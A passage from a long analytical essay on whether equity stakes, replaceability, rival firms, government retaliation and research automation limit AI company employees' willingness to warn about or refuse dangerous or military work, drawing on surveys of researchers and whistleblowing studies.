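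Until then, charities have the same interest in Anthropic's share price as the employees do. The estimated value of pledged stock, matching shares and a separate company fund fell from $156 billion to about $144 billion within days as the shares dropped from around $95 to $87.64. Charities hoping for some of that money have a reason to soften their criticism of Anthropic, so the pledges may weaken outside scrutiny too.

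### Whether a costly warning is more convincing

Some defenders of equity argue that a warning is more credible when it costs the speaker money. Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. Employees without stock would warn about 80% of dangerous models and, through excessive caution, 20% of safe ones. Hearing a warning should then raise the outsider's estimate to

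(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%.

Now suppose that owning stock makes employees more reluctant to warn, so that they give warnings for 40% of dangerous models and 2% of safe ones. A warning then raises the estimated chance of danger to 83%. But employees warn about only half as many dangerous models as they would without stock, so when nobody warns, the chance of danger is about 13% rather than 6%.

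These figures are invented, and different ones would change the balance. But when the speaker is an evaluator, a missed danger matters more than a doubtful warning, because the company can check the warning by running more tests. One critic of the credibility argument said a sound process would settle in advance what the company does at each level of risk, so nobody would have to prove their sincerity by losing money. The commenter who had raised the argument replied that companies lacked such a process, but still thought companies should pay evaluators in cash.

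The effect of a stockholder's warning also depends on the audience. Within a company, a stockholder can tell colleagues that they will all lose money and should accept the loss. Outsiders find it harder to tell what is in the company's interest. Many suspect that AI companies talk about human extinction because it makes their products sound powerful, so a stockholder's warning may look like advertising to them.

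Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, tried to answer that suspicion. In Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said that he had left after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, and so had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Like Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked his vested stock when he left OpenAI, Coxon could point to a financial sacrifice. He could also say that he had no stake left in Anthropic, which an employee who gives a warning but stays cannot say.

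Coxon still owned stock in OpenAI, his previous employer. But his warning concerned the whole industry, while one about Anthropic alone might have helped OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors. His resignation post had already spread widely when he told Axios about the lost equity, so the sacrifice probably does not explain why so many people read the post, and it is unknown whether it made them more likely to believe him.

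### What would remove the conflict

The four main remedies differ in whose stake they remove and who bears the cost.

| Remedy | What it removes | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for everyone | Price exposure and unvested stock for all staff | The need to keep a salary, and the stakes that founders already own | A large cash bill, and recruits who prefer a rival's stock |
| Cash of equal value for safety evaluators | The same, for evaluators only | The stakes of the executives and colleagues who respond to their findings | A small cash bill, and disputes over who counts as an evaluator |
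| Voluntary refusal | The stake of each person who refuses | Everybody else's stake | A large pay cut for the most conscientious, and less money for charity |
| Later divestment | Price exposure on stock already sold | Unvested stock and new grants | Any later rise in the price of the stock sold |

Anthropic could afford to replace equity with cash, whether for all staff or only for evaluators. Fore put its workforce at more than 2,500 in August 2026. If equity grants averaged $1 million a year per person, replacing them for 2,500 people would cost $2.5 billion a year. That is about 2% of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz calculated the company had on hand, though it has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing. Replacing equity for 100 evaluators at the same rate would cost $100 million a year.

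Setting a cash payment equal in value to stock is harder than finding the money for it. A company has to value the stock on the day it would have granted it. If the price then triples, an evaluator paid in cash ends up with a third of what a colleague receives, and may move to a job that offers stock. Carlsmith similarly argued that paying safety staff less, or pressing them to refuse equity, would give researchers who care about both safety and money a reason to work on making models more powerful instead. If the price collapses because an evaluator stopped a release, the evaluator keeps the cash while colleagues lose their savings. Some commenters on the 2024 post feared that this difference would make colleagues less willing to accept an evaluator's findings.

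Paying only evaluators in cash also leaves the conflict of interest in place where Carlsmith thought it was greatest. An unbiased report may still go to an executive with billions of dollars in stock, and to colleagues who would lose money by acting on it. Paying evaluators in cash can therefore give a company better information without making the company more willing to act on it.

Employees who sell their stock keep most of their pay, but they have to sell early. Insider-trading law generally forbids employees of a listed company to sell stock based on important private information, so an evaluator who has just discovered a serious danger may have to keep the stock until the public knows. A standing instruction to sell each batch of shares as it vests would reduce this problem.

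Commenters on the 2024 post suggested other forms of pay. One was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial. Another was a large prize for evaluators whose warnings proved correct, with no pay before then. The prize would reward accuracy, but only people with other income could afford to do the work, and whoever provided that income might influence their findings.

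No leading AI company is known to pay its evaluators in cash instead of stock. Anthropic has instead tried to select people who care less about money. Its interviewers have asked candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026). This relies on self-knowledge even more than Thomas's defence did, because candidates must predict their reaction to wealth they do not yet have. They can also guess which answer the interviewer wants, and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching. Axios reported that Anthropic does not negotiate over pay, which leaves recruits little room to ask for cash instead of stock.

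The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is less specific. It encourages companies to use incentives and staff independence to promote unbiased risk assessments, according to a summary by ASIS, an association of security professionals. Cash pay would fit that description, but so would many weaker measures.

The nearest existing arrangement is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no stake in the company. But they oversee it from outside and depend on employees who own stock for much of what they know about its models. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. It could come closer to being one if it employed its own safety researcher, who would own no Anthropic stock and whom the company could not fire. The researcher would then have no financial stake in the share price and no fear of losing a salary,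 but would need full access to Anthropic's models and test results.

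## The view that replacement, rivals and governments matter more than stakes

A researcher who owns no stock and has no fear of dismissal may still change nothing by objecting. The company can give the work to someone else, a customer can take the contract to a rival, and a government can punish a company that sides with its staff. On this view, researchers' power depends less on how companies pay them than on how badly companies need them, and companies may need them less each year as AI takes over more of the research.

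### Replacement

When an employee refuses a task, their replacement will probably object to it less. The project then goes ahead roughly on schedule, and the company may also have lost one of its critics.

How easily managers can fill the vacancy depends on how many people could do the job. Let *N* be the number of qualified people the company can call on, *f* the fraction of them who refuse and *k* the number the project needs. The company can staff the project as long as

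(1 − *f*) × *N* ≥ *k*.

If a project needs ten engineers and 200 could do the work, a refusal by 60% of them still leaves 80. More than 95% would have to refuse before managers ran short. But if only twelve people have the skills, three refusals would leave the project short. Replacement also takes longer when a whole team leaves at once, because nobody remains to train the recruits.

Senior AI researchers are closer to the group of twelve. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* describes elite researchers as the people who drive progress in AI models. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reports that attrition is a major concern for managers at Google DeepMind's London office, which has had no layoffs in years. Models also change so quickly that one may be out of date by the time a recruit has learned to work on it. Steinhorn's informants support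 a union and have reason to stress how hard they are to replace, but the pay that companies offer such people also suggests that replacing them is hard.

AI companies can enlarge their pool of workers by recruiting elsewhere. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026) describes them drawing professors and students out of universities. This shows that demand for workers continues, but each new recruit could also replace someone who refuses.

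Junior engineers are in a weaker position. Anthropic's study of its own workforce, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues' *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026), found that they made up a smaller share of hires as AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, took on more work. Their share of new technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9%, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (2026). Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark added in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* that the company wants more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". A junior engineer who refuses routine coding can therefore expect a colleague's agents to do it instead.

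The replacement argument is thus already strong for junior staff and much weaker for the most experienced. It also matters only to people who refuse in order to stop a project. Others refuse because they do not want to take part, and a willing replacement does not remove that reason.

### Rivals

Even if no colleague will do the work, another company may. When Google let its Project Maven contract lapse, Palantir took over the work. Lovely listed seven companies with agreements to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified work, so if one withdrew, the Pentagon would still have six suppliers.

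If staff at each of the seven had an even chance of making their employer refuse, and no campaign affected another, the chance that all seven would refuse would be

0.5⁷ ≈ 0.8%.

Lovely's reply is that the rivals' workers have leverage too, and that one success sets a precedent. Suppose the first refusal raised the chance of refusal at each of the other six to 90%. The chance that all seven would refuse would then be

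0.5 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 27%.

The Pentagon would still probably find a supplier, but the campaigners would have a much better chance. But acceptance also sets a precedent, and that is the precedent managers have in 2026. Once several companies have signed, managers at the next one can tell their staff that refusing would achieve nothing.

American labour law makes it harder for staff to act across companies. IPS Journal notes that employers there have to bargain only with their own employees, whereas unions in much of western Europe can negotiate for a whole industry. An industry-wide agreement would be the most direct answer to the argument that rivals will take up any work one company drops, since it would stop every signatory from doing so.

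A refusal can still do some good even if a rival takes the contract. If a harmful system would otherwise be in use for five years and the rival needs nine months to supply a substitute, the refusal prevents 15% of the harm. The customer may also have to pay more or accept a worse system. But a worse system might do more harm, for example if less skilled engineers build a targeting system that hits more of the wrong people. Delay is most useful when a court, a legislature or an election might settle the matter in the meantime.

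A company can also move resources from one project to another. In August 2026 OpenAI placed extra security restrictions on its Astra models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing power assigned to training work on those models fell by 59% in the following week, while the amount assigned to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the reduction. If employees stopped a project, the company might similarly move its computing power elsewhere, and whether they had achieved anything would depend on how the company used it.

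### Governments

Unlike most customers, a government can investigate a supplier, regulate it or shut it out of other business. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Trump administration designated the company a supply-chain risk. A chief executive inclined to side with staff has to consider that the government might respond this way.

Earlier, a company concerned only with money dropped a project when departures, delay and damage to its reputation would cost more than the project was worth. Retaliation adds a term, *G*, for the losses the company expects the government to impose if it gives way:

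*n* × *c* + *D* + *R* > *V* + *G*.

In the example of the $450 million project, losing five key researchers at $100 million each was enough to change the company's decision. If the company expects the government to cost it a further $600 million for changing that decision, eleven researchers would have to leave.

A state can make *G* much larger than the contract in dispute, and it can threaten every supplier at once. But its power is limited because courts may overturn a punishment and officials may need the product. Lovely noted that even after the designation, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had left federal agencies more dependent on the company than ever.

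Stakes also matter more than this view implies when a company faces retaliation. If retaliation cut the company's value by 10%, a researcher with $5 million in stock would lose $500,000, ten times the loss in the earlier example, and an executive with $30 billion would lose $3 billion. One signature on a petition would still have little effect on whether that happened. But senior staff with large holdings, whose support could decide the matter, would have a strong financial reason to advise the company to comply.

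### Automation

Leaders have usually needed many other people to carry out their plans. Tom Davidson and colleagues argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this has been a check on anyone trying to seize power, since soldiers and officials can refuse to cooperate, and that AI able to do their work would remove that check. Executives at an AI company face a similar check on a smaller scale, because they cannot build a new model without researchers willing to work on it.

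AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share at more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, and reports that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. But coding is only part of research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, estimated what the extra code was worth with a standard economic formula:

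research output = code^*b* × other work^(1 − *b*).

Here *b* is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If *b* is one half and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The result changed little when Kwa assumed that coding and other work were somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other. Kwa settled on about 2.5 after allowing for wordier and less useful code, though some colleagues at METR disagreed.

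METR later studied Anthropic's overall progress, which also depends on computing power. Its team had unusually wide access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, although the team would not have been surprised by a speedup of about 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

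None of this has yet made experienced researchers dispensable, and it may have given them more leverage. If a researcher with agents does the work of two and a half researchers without them, the company loses that much work when the researcher leaves, unless a colleague can take over the agents. Colleagues have little attention to spare. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that agents at Anthropic spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions with Claude waiting for a human reply. OpenAI found that when agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of those tasks had needed at least one human intervention. A strike by the people who direct the agents would therefore slow research quickly, although the agents could keep some routine maintenance going.

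The effect reverses once agents can choose their own direction and judge their own results. Losing even an excellent researcher would then do the company very little harm.

Hiring does not yet show such a reversal. Anthropic tripled in size in a year and added technical positions, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. But in an internal survey in April, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. The company is adding technical staff more slowly than it otherwise would, and mostly at senior levels. Published figures are too patchy to show whether researchers' pay has fallen, and the very large packages for a few stars are little guide to what other researchers earn.

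Anthropic has also tested whether Claude is acquiring the judgement that makes senior staff valuable. It took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. A separate copy of Claude that knew how the session ended compared the answers with the researcher's choice. It rated the best model's suggestion as better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when the human choice could have been better, so the test does not show that Claude has better judgement than researchers in general. Still, the improvement over five months suggests that the leverage researchers get from their judgement could weaken.

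Forecasts of full automation vary. In September Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads most of the research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it fully by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, but it would work under human supervision, so at least a few people could still object. Experts at the workshop behind *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues) disagreed about whether full automation was coming at all. Entry-level jobs are already being lost, but the loss of senior researchers' leverage is still a prediction. It could come true before a newly hired researcher's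 four-year grant has vested.

The prospect of replacement gives researchers a reason to use their leverage soon. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they wanted a union before companies could claim that automation had made researchers replaceable. Any concessions they win would have to outlast their bargaining power. The union's demands include a contractual right to refuse work, which is of little use to someone the company no longer employs, and an independent oversight body, which might survive a smaller workforce.

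Automation could also make equity matter more. Researchers who expect AI to replace them cannot count on another salary, and rivals that no longer need them will not compensate them for stock they forfeit. Their holdings may be their only share in the profits of the technology that replaces them. They would then have the strongest financial reason to keep quiet in the last years when speaking up could make a difference.

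### What staff know about their own work

Workers cannot refuse to build something if they do not know they are building it. Engineers, contractors, cloud workers, data labellers and vendors at different firms all contribute to an AI system, as IPS Journal points out, and few of them see how customers use it. Security classification hides military uses even from most of a company's own staff.

General-purpose models make it harder for employees to refuse only military work. The nine Google engineers who refused to build an air gap in 2018 knew that it would help the company win military contracts, and they could decline that one feature. A researcher who makes Gemini better at reasoning improves every product that relies on it, including any classified ones. The researcher has no separate military task to turn down, so refusing would mean not improving the model at all.

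People who do know what is going on often cannot tell anyone. METR said that Anthropic had removed from the published assessment most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable commercial motive, and METR remained free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But an employee with the same information would also have to keep it confidential, and outsiders would find it hard to check a warning made without the evidence.

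AI agents may also leave colleagues knowing less about one another's work. One Anthropic employee missed the small favours people used to ask of each other, each of which created "a little debt, a little mutual awareness". At OpenAI, several teams saw attendance fall at their technical help sessions for researchers, and one team stopped holding them. These are anecdotes, but requests for help are a common way for people to learn what another team is doing.

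Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted a related finding from the Anthropic study, which described private work that leaves no shared record as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged". Keeping more work in shared channels could help staff discover a troubling project, but it could also make them reluctant to discuss it, since managers can read those channels too. Executives and senior researchers will usually have the fullest view of a project, and they also tend to own the most stock.

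### Who goes first

Staff who know about a project and could stop it together may still fail to act, because each person who acts makes a personal sacrifice for a benefit that everyone shares. Economists call this a collective action problem.

Imagine 1,000 employees who could certainly stop a project if they all signed a letter. Each signature adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of success and carries a 1% risk of dismissal, which would cost the signatory $3 million in unvested stock. The expected cost of signing is

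1% × $3,000,000 = $30,000.

If all 1,000 employees sign, each gets the cancellation for $30,000. But an employee deciding alone gets only a thousandth of the cancellation for the same price, so they have reason to sign only if they value stopping the project at more than $30 million. Employees who value it between those two sums would like everyone to sign, but each does better by leaving the signing to others.

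Each signatory's risk falls as more people sign, because a company can dismiss ten people more easily than 1,000. The first few have to sign without that protection, and they have reason to worry. Lovely reported that Google fired 50 employees in 2024 after protests against a contract with the Israeli government. One solution is to collect signatures privately and publish the letter only once enough people have signed.

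DeepMind's organisers have tried to reduce the risk by remaining anonymous. After an earlier vote to unionise, the London office's 1,200 employees are due to vote on whether the union should formally negotiate for them. The organisers hope that more than half will take part. A ballot lets people support the campaign without being the first to put their name to it. Even if the union wins, what it can negotiate about would remain unsettled. DeepMind's management argues that staff may bargain over matters such as holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts the company accepts.

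People also consider more than their own gains and losses. IPS Journal argues that many technology workers chose their careers because they believed technology could benefit society, and feel betrayed when an employer uses their work for something they consider harmful. Such people may sign a petition because they would be ashamed not to, even if one more name makes no difference. This helps to explain why petitions attract hundreds of signatures. Yet only 1.3% of workers in America's professional and technical services belong to a union, which suggests that anger over a particular project rarely leads to lasting organisation.

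A different pay scheme could make it cheaper to sign first. With $300,000 of unvested stock instead of $3 million, the expected cost of signing would fall to $3,000, and an employee deciding alone would sign if stopping the project were worth more than $3 million to them. That is still 1,000 times the value required if everyone signed together, because the ratio depends on how many supporters the campaign needs, not on their pay.

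## What researchers say they object to, and how many act on it

Published surveys show which kinds of work AI researchers oppose and what they say they would do if their employer took it on, but not how much they would give up to stop a project. Many more researchers say they would resign than appear to have done so, although some refusals never become public.

### Weapons, logistics and disaster relief

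*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports the most detailed survey, which is now seven years old. The survey went to 3,030 people who had papers accepted at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 of them (17%) answered at least part of it in September and October 2019. Each respondent was shown two of three military uses of AI and rated how strongly they supported or opposed researchers in their country working on each, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). Those who opposed a use then said what they would do if their own organisation decided to work on it.

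| Use of AI | Average rating | Strongly opposed | Opponents who would do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets by themselves | −1.3 | 58% | Under 1% |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% | 4% |
| Military logistics | 0.5 | 6% | 8% |

The average respondent opposed work on autonomous weapons for the armed forces but mildly favoured helping them with logistics. If their employer began such weapons work, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out in the media or online.

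The 31% is a poor forecast of resignations because it combines people who would resign with people who would only threaten to, which is a much smaller sacrifice. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, where the question was probably more hypothetical. If nobody who ignored the survey would have resigned or threatened to, the figure would fall to about 5% of those invited, though that is an extreme assumption. Zhang and colleagues saw no worrying bias in the traits they could compare, but they could not compare the two groups' attitudes to weapons.

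Respondents also rated how much they trusted institutions to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Those working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, while the American public gave it 1.56 in a 2018 survey. The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Among companies, respondents put OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft well ahead of Facebook. Researchers who trust Google more than the Pentagon may protest when Google works for the Pentagon, yet have few doubts about Google's own products.

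Among AI professionals in industry who answered a 2020 survey, more felt positive than negative about working on AI projects funded by the Pentagon. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), emailed about 4,000 AI professionals at American companies between March and May 2020, but only 160 (4%) replied. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, whose title quotes two of the replies, reported that 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and under a quarter were negative.

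They also asked each respondent about one of five imaginary contracts. Of those who read about forecasting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86% were willing to work on it. Of the 19 who read about headsets that would make American soldiers more effective in battle, eight (42%) were willing. With so few respondents, the true figure could easily lie anywhere between about 23% and 64%. The difference between humanitarian and battlefield work is more reliable, because it held when Aiken and colleagues compared all the contracts of each kind.

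When asked what they would do if their employer bid for the contract, 36% of respondents said they would ask to join the project and 20% said they would avoid it. Resigning or threatening to resign was among the three least popular answers. Much of the difference from the 31% in the 2019 survey must come from what the question asked about, since a weather forecast or a headset is less alarming than an autonomous lethal weapon. CSET later compared these results with another survey of the technology sector. In both, most professionals were willing to do defence work, but their views depended on its purpose.

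A campaign against all military contracts would therefore divide staff who might unite against autonomous weapons. Managers can weaken opposition by accepting military logistics contracts first, or by describing a contract by its least controversial use.

### Whether one AI worker in six has quit over harm

In a British survey, 16% of people in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. Belfield cited the survey, among other evidence, to show that AI workers would leave a job on principle. The figures come from *People, Power and Technology*, which Miller and Coldicutt (2019) produced for the think tank Doteveryone. The polling company Ipsos MORI surveyed 1,010 people in British technology jobs between 25 February and 6 March 2019. It used an online panel and set no quotas for different roles, according to the technical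 note to Ipsos' *Technology Professionals Survey*, which gives no response rate.

Respondents said whether they had experienced a situation at work where decisions about a technology "could have negative consequences for people or society". Of the 1,010, 287 (28%) had. Of those, 53 (18%) had left a company as a result, which is 5% of the whole sample. Among AI workers, 59% had seen such a decision and 27% of those had left. Multiplying the two gives

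59% × 27% ≈ 16%.

Miller and Coldicutt's report does not give the number of AI workers in the sample. It found that 16% of them had left a company for this reason, but only 53 people in the entire survey had done so, so the sample included at most about 330 AI workers and probably far fewer. If there were 100, the 16% would represent 16 people, and sampling error alone would allow a true figure between about 10% and 24%.

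The question was also very broad. Respondents mentioned addictive features, poor testing and job losses from automation, and they could count anything from any point in their careers. Of the AI workers who reported a concern, 93% said it was resolved satisfactorily, which is hard to reconcile with the departures. Perhaps many of those who left had never reported their concern, or respondents were recalling several incidents at once. The survey is reasonable evidence that some British AI workers had left jobs over products they disliked, but it provides very little evidence of how many people would leave a leading AI company over a dangerous model.

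### Surveillance, war and extinction

Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide*, surveyed software developers in Silicon Valley and found that they often faced ethical dilemmas and pressure from above. IT Brew (2026) reported that the survey covered 421 developers in 2024, and that more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Yet 74% said they would build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties", such as a security tool for watching citizens. The survey covered developers in general and asked different questions from earlier research, so it does not show that AI researchers have become more tolerant of surveillance since 2019.

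By 2026, staff at the leading AI companies were also organising over the pace of AI development. *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement released in July, called for government help to build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. A copy of the list of signatories saved on 28 July by akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, had 1,134 names. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic (roughly a fifth of its workforce), 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta.

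That is a large share, but signing did not require anyone to defy their employer or commit to stop work. Anthropic's chief executive, several of its other founders and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, according to Fortune (2026). Even so, 267 people, or 24% of the total, withheld their names. They may have feared future employers or public attention more than their current managers.

Researchers were already concerned about extinction in 2022. In a survey that year by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5% (Fortune, September 2026). The figure rose to 10% when the question specified that humans had lost control of AI. The second outcome is included in the first and so cannot be more likely, which means the wording or the mix of respondents must have affected the results.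 Small differences between such surveys therefore mean little.

People who worry about extinction do not necessarily worry about surveillance or war. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues' respondents placed mass surveillance and bias in criminal justice among their five most important issues out of 13, but they gave less weight than the American public did to making AI safe and aligned with human values. Employees who object to surveillance or war can ask their employer to turn down a customer, but those who fear extinction may want the whole industry to slow down, and may think they can do more good by staying at a leading company than by leaving. A petition against a Pentagon contract could therefore fail to attract many of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. None of these surveys shows how far the two groups overlap.

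A survey by AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, may provide better evidence. AIWI has invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to say anonymously what concerns them and what stops them from speaking up. It has promised a report but does not appear to have published any results yet.

### What engineers do with their concerns

For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers about ethical concerns they had had at work. Between May and August 2022 they collected 115 survey responses and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Most did not work at leading AI companies, and all had chosen to take part, so the study cannot show how common such concerns are, but it does describe in detail what people did about them. The most frequent concerns were military uses (raised by 17 people), privacy (14), advertising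 (13) and surveillance (11).

Many engineers began with a technical fix or an argument that would appeal to managers. One wanted to stop a project that would identify people from photographs. The engineer told managers that the team was too small and persuaded them to build a simpler tool that checked whether two photographs showed the same person. Others asked for a different project or pretended to do the work. One engineer, who was asked to help emails get past spam filters, deliberately wrote a poor program.

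Some threatened to leave. One person on a hospital software project refused to rush out an update that might endanger patients and told a manager to "write me up or fire me." Management reconsidered. Resignation was usually a last resort, and its results were mixed. One client cancelled a project after the engineer left. In another case, someone refused a contract and the company hired somebody else. The person who refused thought it might have been better to accept the contract and do the job badly.

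Engineers had the most success when their concerns did not threaten the business. Managers were glad to hear about an error in safety software for cranes. But an engineer at a payday lender saw no point in complaining about payday loans, since that would have meant asking the founders to close the company. An AI researcher who thinks nobody should build more powerful models is in much the same position.

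Money affected what people felt able to do. Savings, low debt and having no dependants made it easier to act, and one interviewee no longer needed the salary after receiving a life insurance payment. Acting was harder for people with families to support, medical conditions or work visas, since a visa holder who loses a job may have to find another quickly or leave the country. These accounts support the idea that a financial cushion helps people object, though the money came from savings and family rather than company stock.

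### Why so few people resign

Some of the gap between what people say and what they do exists because they have easier ways to refuse than resigning. In the 2019 survey, 75% of those who opposed autonomous weapons said they would avoid working on them, while 42% said they would resign or threaten to. A researcher who moves to another team has avoided the work and may have no reason to leave the company. Rob Howard, a developer interviewed by IT Brew, said many organisations would agree to such a move, though it would not help someone who objected to the company's whole business.

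Newspapers rarely report quiet refusals, so public records make researchers look more compliant than they are. In *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it!*, Abdalla (2025) searched American newspapers up to March 2025 and found 153 actions by workers at Google and Microsoft, including leaks, petitions, lawsuits and resignations. Of these, 22 concerned war or Palestine and 43 concerned pay and working conditions. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then declined, perhaps because companies treated protesters more harshly or because editors lost interest.

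Other employees do not know enough about their work to refuse it. In Aiken and colleagues' survey, only 17% of those who answered the question on funding said they always knew who was paying for their projects.

Employees also lose more by resigning than by answering a survey. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, a 2026 study of whistleblowers in several industries, found that speaking out had harmed their careers in 43% to 57% of cases. Only 13% had reported anonymously. The cases are not a random sample, since a complaint that a manager settles quietly is unlikely to become a case study. But an employee deciding whether to go public is likely to think of well-known cases like these.

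Not every resignation is a protest. When the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, he wrote of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" but did not give a reason for leaving, according to CNN (2026). Two of xAI's founders left the same week without a clear explanation. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic is easier to classify because he said that both Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating their competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). The number of protest resignations is therefore somewhere between the number of people as explicit as Coxon and the total number who leave, some of whom simply want another job.

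### Who joins and who stays

People can also act on their ethics before taking a job. Some of Widder and colleagues' participants turned down job offers or ignored job advertisements, which many thought easier than resigning. Among Aiken and colleagues' respondents, concerns about the Pentagon had most often affected where they chose to work and which projects they took. Respondents who had done Pentagon-funded work were more positive about it. The experience may have reassured them, or people who already approved of such work may have been more likely to take it.

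This sorting can reduce the share of opponents inside a company without changing anybody's mind. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees oppose military work, and the company signs a military contract. Over the next year, 30% of the opponents and 10% of everyone else leave. The company replaces all 160 with people who know about the contract, and only 10% of the new hires object to it. Opponents now make up 23% of the staff, down from 30%. If the company then triples in size, as Anthropic did in a year, and recruits the same kind of people, the share falls to 14%. The number of opponents has grown from 300 to 426, but managers have nearly four times as many willing employees to choose from.

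Companies can also gain critics when researchers change employers. In 2024 Jan Leike left OpenAI over safety and took much the same job at Anthropic. Fortune (2024) described the move as a sign that a reputation for safety could help companies recruit. His move left OpenAI with one fewer critic and gave Anthropic an employee who cared about safety but was still willing to work for a company building advanced AI.

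Anthropic's workforce may therefore be unusually worried about extinction and unusually willing to build AI. Carlsmith, who put the risk at 10% or more before joining, is an example. Researchers who share that worry but think nobody should build AI are more likely to stay away, so a survey of current staff would miss them. A survey of conference authors would include some of them, but it would exaggerate the opposition that managers face from their own employees.

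### The missing data on equity

None of these surveys breaks down its results by how much equity respondents owned, so it is impossible to tell whether the people who said they would resign had small stakes or whether those who stayed were protecting large ones.

Zhang and colleagues found that researchers in universities and in industry held broadly similar views on military AI. Universities do not pay staff in stock, so this is indirect evidence that owning stock may have little effect on what researchers think about autonomous weapons. But few technology companies depended on such weapons for their value in 2019. Stock could have much more influence on researchers' views of the models that now account for most of an AI company's value.

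In the British survey, 26% of senior managers who had seen a potentially harmful decision had left a company as a result, compared with 18% of all respondents who had seen one. Senior people usually earn more and own more stock, so this is some evidence against the idea that wealth keeps people in their jobs. But they may also have found new jobs more easily, or seen worse decisions. Andrew Duca, the founder of a tax software company, suggested in IT Brew that high pay does influence people. Giving his opinion of developers in general, he said that with seven-figure pay you would "turn your head to a lot of things".

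To find out whether equity affects employees' willingness to object, researchers would need to record vested and unvested equity separately before a dispute began, then follow everyone, including those who left. Adding a question about equity to the next survey would not be enough. Employees with a lot of vested stock have often stayed for years, partly because they approve of the company, and the survey would miss colleagues who left in protest. Researchers could also compare willingness to object shortly before and shortly after a large block of stock vested. Employees' ethical views would be unlikely to change in those few weeks, but they would lose far less stock if they were fired.

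## Stock options and whistleblowing: the evidence from corporate fraud

No survey has recorded how much equity AI researchers own, but accounting researchers have compared staff equity with whistleblowing at companies accused of fraud. Employees play a large part in exposing such frauds. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 came to light. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets.

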